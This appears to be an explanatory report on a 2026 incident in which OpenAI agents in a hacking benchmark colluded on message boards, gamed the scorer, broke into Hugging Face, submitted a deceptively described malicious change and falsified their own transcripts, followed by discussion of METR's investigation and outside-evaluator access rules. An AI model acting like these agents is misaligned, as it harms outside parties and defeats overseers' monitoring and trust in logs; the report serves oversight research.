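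About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had already prevented METR from measuring its time horizon reliably.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the incident to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert on 19 July about different activity.

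### What the agents were looking for

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw gives an agent no way to reach the flag. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without doing the task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

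The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. According to METR, they could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not check these labels in detail.

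OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution. But the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

### Four places to look for the cause

The table lists facts that contributed to the incident and whether an evaluator could have found them by testing one isolated agent many times.

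| Level | Fact | Would repeated tests of one isolated agent show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It looked for unauthorised ways to pass when it could not do a task | Yes, if the evaluator read the transcripts |
| Group | Agents that found the message board pooled their work and joined the attack | No |
| Test environment | Some tasks were impossible, and the agents shared a service | The first only indirectly, the second no |
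| Company | Staff had seen earlier warning signs, and the tests had resumed | No |

OpenAI found plenty of evidence about the model when it reviewed the training records. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post with a tool that could not do this. The agent took control of its machine to change the time, and received a reward for doing so. This kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

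After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate depends heavily on the software and instructions the model runs with. In preliminary experiments, it fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with those that OpenAI uses in its products.

Testing an agent alone can't show whether it would join a group. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part in it. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents also risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help others. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

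Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. An evaluator who ran 1,000 isolated tests would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no agent do so. If a company launched 30,000 agents together, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one starting a board, and one is enough because the others can find its messages. In July, agents started two boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

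Even if an isolated test caught the behaviour, it would probably look harmless. In a training run on 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Someone reading only that run's transcript would see an odd request that nobody answered, but agents began finding such notes the next day.

Communication between agents also makes a test's standard error misleading, because the runs are no longer independent. If one agent's discovery reaches a thousand others, their thousand results may contain little more information than a single result.

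An evaluator with black-box access could study these group effects by running many agents together or by giving a single agent a simulated message board. The evaluator would have to think of doing so, just as someone had to think of removing the guardrails in Santos-Grueiro's grid.

### Impossible tasks and missed warnings

The scores gave only indirect evidence about the test environment. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But a task that no model has solved may be impossible or very hard. More failed attempts can't show which it is, so someone has to examine the program and its flaw.

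ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. For 898 tasks, that would be at least 269. If both figures are right and refer to the same tasks, models had passed about 70 or more of these impossible tasks in some other way. A scorer that only compares flags would count those passes as successes.

The company's own records contained several warnings:

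- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the shared service unavailable. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

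OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

No test of the model would have revealed these decisions, even with full access to its weights. An evaluator would have needed incident records and interviews with staff, which are forms of outside-the-box access.

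OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly where its staff used models for programming. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not check that claim, because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They received raw chains of thought and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

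| Visit | Transcripts | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The full message board records arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The investigators traced messages to their authors and found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They reconstructed the agents' joint projects and discovered that some transcripts contained false records |

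OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. To see how much this selection left out, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages clearly about attacking Hugging Face and could trace only a quarter of them to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for some missed matches, METR estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

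Reading the same transcripts more carefully would not have recovered the other 70 percent. The message board exposed the gap in the sample because it was a separate record, just as the CDC's dose count exposed the gap in the vaccination surveys.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript that matched a simple search for the main message board. The investigators traced another 100 random messages and found the probable author of 99 (the 95% interval extends down to about 95 percent). But many transcripts had short gaps or ended early, so METR estimates it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. It also found some communication outside the board, which it believes was a small part of the total.

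### More records than people could read

The investigators had nearly complete records, but these held far more text than they could read. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. Even at 1 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to nearly a billion words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens of text a minute. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

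Some of the errors were substantial. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change, with an innocent-looking description, to a private Hugging Face project. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

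Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to read every transcript ten times would reduce its random errors but not a consistent tendency to excuse such behaviour. There was also a conflict of interest, because agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR saw no sign that the AI readers lied but was not confident it would have noticed. A model from another developer might have made different errors, and the investigators could have looked more closely at the transcripts on which the two models disagreed.

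Some of METR's figures depend on how the AI readers interpreted a question. According to the final classifier, at least 20 percent of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. METR expects that 20 percent is too low.

The scans were more informative when they found almost nothing, even among weak candidates. One scan searched every transcript for agents that tried to warn a person about the cheating or the attack. It found none that tried and between three and six that considered it. The scan could have missed a few such agents, but probably not hundreds.

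### Transcripts that the agents could change

METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsified parts show commands the agent did not run or results its commands did not produce. An earlier scan for deception had missed them.

All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the method. METR can't rule out subtler ones, but expects that agents capable of hiding large changes would have left some intermediate cases. It found no successful attempt to erase earlier parts of a transcript during the period it examined.

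OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs or did not count these small tests. Neither report explains the difference.

METR had relied on transcripts to identify cheating when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol. That works only if the model can't change what the transcript records. If agents can break out of their sandboxes, an evaluator also needs logs that the developer keeps where the agents can't reach them.

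### Questions outside the investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and the reasoning they gave between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. They also did not ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

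According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should cover such root causes, and this work could take weeks or months. More transcripts from July would not have revealed these causes. The investigators would have needed the training records and a working copy of the research model.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the report mentions any important redactions. It also says it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

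In November 2026, California's attorney general alleged that the incident was one of 80. METR's investigation did not examine whether there was a broader pattern, so it can't confirm or refute this. In its August report, OpenAI had called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. According to the same report, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so unauthorised access to outside accounts had happened before.

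### An assessment of four companies

METR had already tried to assess whole companies before the incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into three parts:

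- Means: what harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards?

Tests of a model can provide evidence about the first two, but the third depends on the company. An agent that is good at hiding its activity may fail where staff watch closely, and a less capable one may succeed where nobody is watching.

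METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

The agents in the July incident do not quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had started them and given them a task. But for days they communicated and attacked another company without the knowledge of the people responsible for stopping them. They were also not very robust, since many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

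The participating companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor important to the assessment.

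A company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its information, without METR disclosing the withdrawal, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. If companies with worse safeguards were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry's safeguards look better than they are, and adding more companies on the same terms would not remove that bias.

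The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI's agents left their first known note on the shared service in May, so even unlimited access to the company in March would not have revealed the message board. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic later promised to accept embedded evaluators, who could see such changes as they happen.

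## Who gets which access: European rules and the agreements of 2026

METR could assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI only because the four companies agreed to take part. European law gives companies less choice about outside evaluation, but it leaves open how much evaluators should see. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies, though the two companies' terms differ a good deal.

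### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, sets out how to do this in more detail. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, the people who evaluate a signatory's model should get:

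- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought, activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores that the model converts into output probabilities)
- information such as the system prompt, training data, test questions and earlier results, again where appropriate
- enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories should also have independent outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than an existing one, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

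It is less clear whether outsiders should get everything on the Appendix 3.4 list. Apollo Research describes the list as access for a company's in-house evaluators, while Charnock and colleagues apply it to outsiders as well. They also cite Measure 3.5 of the Code, under which outsiders who monitor a model after its release should get its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They argue that outsiders probably need the same access before release, when the security risks and costs are about the same.

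The word "appropriate" is also a difficulty because the minimum it sets depends partly on companies' own habits. A company can meet it by following best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, and best practice means what model developers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. Developers have given outside evaluators limited access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They add that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not guarantee that a company complies with the Code.

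Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to examine models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

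Unlike METR, the Commission therefore doesn't need a company's consent. But Article 92 does not mention activations, weights or interviews with staff, and it also uses the word "appropriate", so companies and the Commission may disagree about how far the power extends.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the Code's three standards concrete. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time. The table summarizes each level and gives an example of a claim that an evaluator could support with it and one that would require more than it provides.

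| Level | What the evaluator gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Black-box access, with the raw chain of thought and versions without refusals or filters; the system prompt; brief statements about the company's own tests; at least 20 business days | Without its safeguards, the model solved 40 percent of these hacking tasks | Further training would not raise that figure |
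| AL2 (state of the art) | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed account of the company's test methods; at least 20 business days | Training on correct answers did not raise the model's score on these tasks | The model's activations showed no sign that it recognised the test |
| AL3 (more innovative) | Also full access to activations and gradients, training with the evaluator's own objective, a breakdown of the training data and the company's full test reports; more than 20 business days | The company's published results match its internal reports | The model has not misbehaved while the company's staff were using it |

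Charnock and colleagues class limited access to activations as grey-box, but do not list it under AL2. An evaluator with AL2 could therefore repeat the training that exposed Cedar in the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, but could not run the probes. In that game, training was more useful than the probes. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. In January, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

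More of one kind of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. An evaluator with little time can use output probabilities to get a precise score from fewer runs. But thousands of pages of test reports are of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them.

The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they mostly concern the model. Even AL3 doesn't include incident records, staff interviews or logs of how staff use the model. An evaluator with full AL3 access to OpenAI's models in June 2026 could still have missed both the message boards that agents were using in training and the decision to resume the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

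AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets no fixed levels of access. It says evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access depends on the question. If customers can fine-tune a model, for example, the Forum recommends that evaluators be able to do so too. This approach avoids giving an evaluator gradients when a log file would answer the question. But AEF-1 is not law, and companies and evaluators can disagree about what is "sufficient", just as they can about what is "appropriate".

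### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to stronger outside assessment. Anthropic and other AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access.

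The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

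METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and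 biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with less access. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research, using an unredacted version of the report, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

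Running the model on more tasks would not have exposed these weaknesses, because they were in the argument. But a review of documents can show only that the evidence for a conclusion is poor, not that the conclusion is false. With employee-like access, METR can itself look for the missing evidence, for example by asking survey respondents what they meant.

Some evidence suggests that working inside a company helps evaluators. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR (2026). In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that the breadth and depth of its assessment of four companies let it limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed. METR wrote that report for its supporters, so it had a reason to stress the value of the work. The published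 vulnerabilities are easier to check than this claim.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR and Apollo Research, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour and internals of AI models. Each organisation has a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and earlier versions of models.

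| Evaluator | Task | Size or length | Materials | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Internal tools and conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour and monitoring systems | OpenAI approves which staff they can speak to and can withhold information |
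| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | Other runs are outside the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
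| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internals during training and help to correct faults | Continuing work | Internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The details of the OpenAI agreements come mostly from thezvi, who quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length. Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions: that training did not reward it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

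METR's task is narrower, but METR can choose what to look for within the run and design its own experiments. It could find other reinforcement learning tasks that reward an agent for taking control of its machine, as one did before the July incident. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

The next table pairs each agreement with a question that it should help to answer and one that remains out of reach.

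| Evaluator | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Do Anthropic's safety practices match its description of them? | What have Claude models done for Anthropic's customers? |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Did the training data it received reward subversion? | What would staff outside the approved group have said in private? |
| METR at OpenAI | Did the existing monitors miss misbehaviour in the largest run? | How common is misbehaviour in OpenAI's other runs? |
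| Transluce at OpenAI | Do the alignment tests leave out important situations? | How do the results affect decisions to release a model? |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What changes inside a model as training proceeds? | Does OpenAI keep its safety commitments? |

In 2027, Transluce may get an answer to the question about releases, because the planned second assessment includes information about how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. It is less clear who will answer the question about commitments, since, as thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

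### The promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give evaluators employee-like access. Many researchers said the November agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

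Under Apollo Research's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Such an employee who wanted to report that managers had ignored a warning would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

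Three former OpenAI safety researchers, whom thezvi describes as recently fired, also criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access. All three had worked closely on the METR investigation of the July incident, so they know how OpenAI treated the investigators, though they may also have a grievance against the company. thezvi adds that the dismissals, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, could make current employees more reluctant to talk.

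OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord but, as thezvi notes, did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express.

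Like AEF-1, OpenAI's approach gives each organisation access suited to its task. This can work well for a known problem. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research finished a clearly scoped three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. But someone has to define the task before the work begins. If OpenAI had commissioned a review of its alignment tests in June, the reviewers would have had little reason to look at the service agents used to install software, which contained the message boards. An employee with access to Slack might have come across the boards by accident.

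The agreements are still a large improvement on earlier practice. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received access to the model, a setup guide and OpenAI's updated answers to METR's questionnaire. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by thezvi, called the METR agreement extremely narrow but said the collaborations were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step.

### Control over publication

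In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been asking for significant control over what evaluators published. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

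Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This distinction matches the tiers it announced a few days later. OpenAI said that it wanted only to be able to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

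The two companies' final terms differ less on publication than on access. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even information that supports a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove something merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

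The hard cases are those where a trade secret is also evidence of a risk. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its model more capable but makes the model's written reasoning less reliable. The method would be valuable to competitors, but an evaluator would have to describe it to explain the risk properly. With predefined categories, the evaluator knows before starting which details it may have to leave out. But a category as broad as "information about training" could cover most of what an evaluator needs to discuss in a report on training.

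In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

### Giving outsiders what insiders have

In May, Apollo Research and the nonprofit AVERI had proposed that if a company's own evaluators used a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview away from recognising tests, so under this rule it would have to let outside evaluators do the same, perhaps through an interface with the steering built in.

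The rule usefully requires the company to justify a refusal. It also makes "appropriate" easier to judge, because the company's own methods become the reference point. Apollo Research suggested that governments could adopt the rule when explaining what counts as state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5.

However, equal access based on a company's internal evaluations would give outsiders no right to examine activations if the company never does, or to search a set of logs that nobody inside the company has searched. A company could even avoid an obligation to share a method by not using it.

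By the end of September, Apollo Research was asking for more access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. An employee can follow up something unexpected, whereas an evaluator with a list of agreed materials may have to negotiate first. Apollo Research stood to gain from the proposal because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later did not give it access equivalent to an employee's.

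On 14 October, METR similarly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. The same month, it proposed alignment assessments that would broadly survey misaligned behaviour and the worst outcomes it could plausibly lead to. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools, so METR could run its own experiments on unreleased models.

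METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is "less expansive" than the proposal. A study of one training run can find new kinds of misbehaviour, but METR could not use it to estimate how common they are across the company, because OpenAI's largest run may differ from its other runs.

### Objections to deeper access

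Security is the most serious objection to white-box access. Charnock and colleagues describe how someone can use output probabilities to work out details such as a model's size. Access to activations and gradients might let that person recover some of the model's layers or even its weights. An evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards, for example to plan a cyberattack, or a thief could steal it from the evaluator.

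Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers. Evaluators send requests through an interface that returns, say, the activations from one layer, and the company records every request. Companies can also give evaluators temporary accounts, or have them work in secure rooms or isolated computing environments. Evaluators can take precautions too. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) says that only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs,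 and that new staff practise responding to sensitive questions.

Some technical solutions are less ready. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that can run an analysis without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test questions to the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and such tools are not yet efficient enough for people to rely on them for very large computations.

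Evaluators cannot copy a model by interviewing an engineer or reading an incident report, so the danger to weights is no reason to refuse these kinds of access. Here companies fear losing trade secrets. Reuters reported two proposed safeguards: company staff would watch embedded evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. The first could make employees less frank. The second would be reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and fewer evaluators could compare companies.

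Outside evaluation also takes up the time of company employees, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and check drafts for confidential information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the work and use standard terms instead of negotiating each agreement separately. They also acknowledge that 20 business days of testing may delay a release, or that the company may change the model so much in that time that the results no longer apply. A permanent team inside the company would reduce this problem because it could follow a model through its development.

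The evaluators' dependence on the company is harder to fix, and deeper access may make it worse. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and one with employee-like access has more to lose. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the July incident in response to OpenAI's comments. They say the changes removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

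Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR can probably meet that condition, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. thezvi thinks their agreement looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Even a financially independent evaluator still needs an invitation from the company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But regulators send those examiners, and the bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. The Commission's power to appoint experts under Article 92 is closer to that model.

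### Saying what the evaluator could not see

Readers can't judge an evaluator's conclusion without knowing which records it covers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a company's AI agents try to evade its safeguards during internal use. The evaluator reads 3,000 of the company's recorded sessions, chosen at random, and finds no attempts. By the rule of three, the rate among recorded sessions is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The rate among unrecorded sessions could be anything. The table shows the resulting upper limit for all sessions.

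| Share of sessions recorded | Upper limit after reading 3,000 | Upper limit after reading 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

These limits allow for every unrecorded session containing an attempt, which is very unlikely. The evaluator may have good reasons to believe that the true rate is far lower, but those reasons have to come from outside the 3,000 sessions, and readers need to see them. If the report leaves out the share of sessions recorded, most readers will assume that 0.1 percent applies to the whole company, and reading ten times as many sessions would make this mistake more convincing.

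A useful statement of limits should therefore cover redactions, records the company did not keep, records it refused to share and records the evaluator had no time to read. METR says its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, so readers would know which ones they could not check.

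If a report notes only that a company has redacted something important, readers can't tell whether the missing passage would make the company look better or worse. They learn more if the evaluator has seen the passage and can say whether the conclusion would stand without it. Apollo Research's agreement allows this.

Reporting is harder when the evaluator has only an employee's word. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo Research, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its own conclusions. Readers would still be unable to tell whether OpenAI declined because the statement is false or because it is true and confidential.
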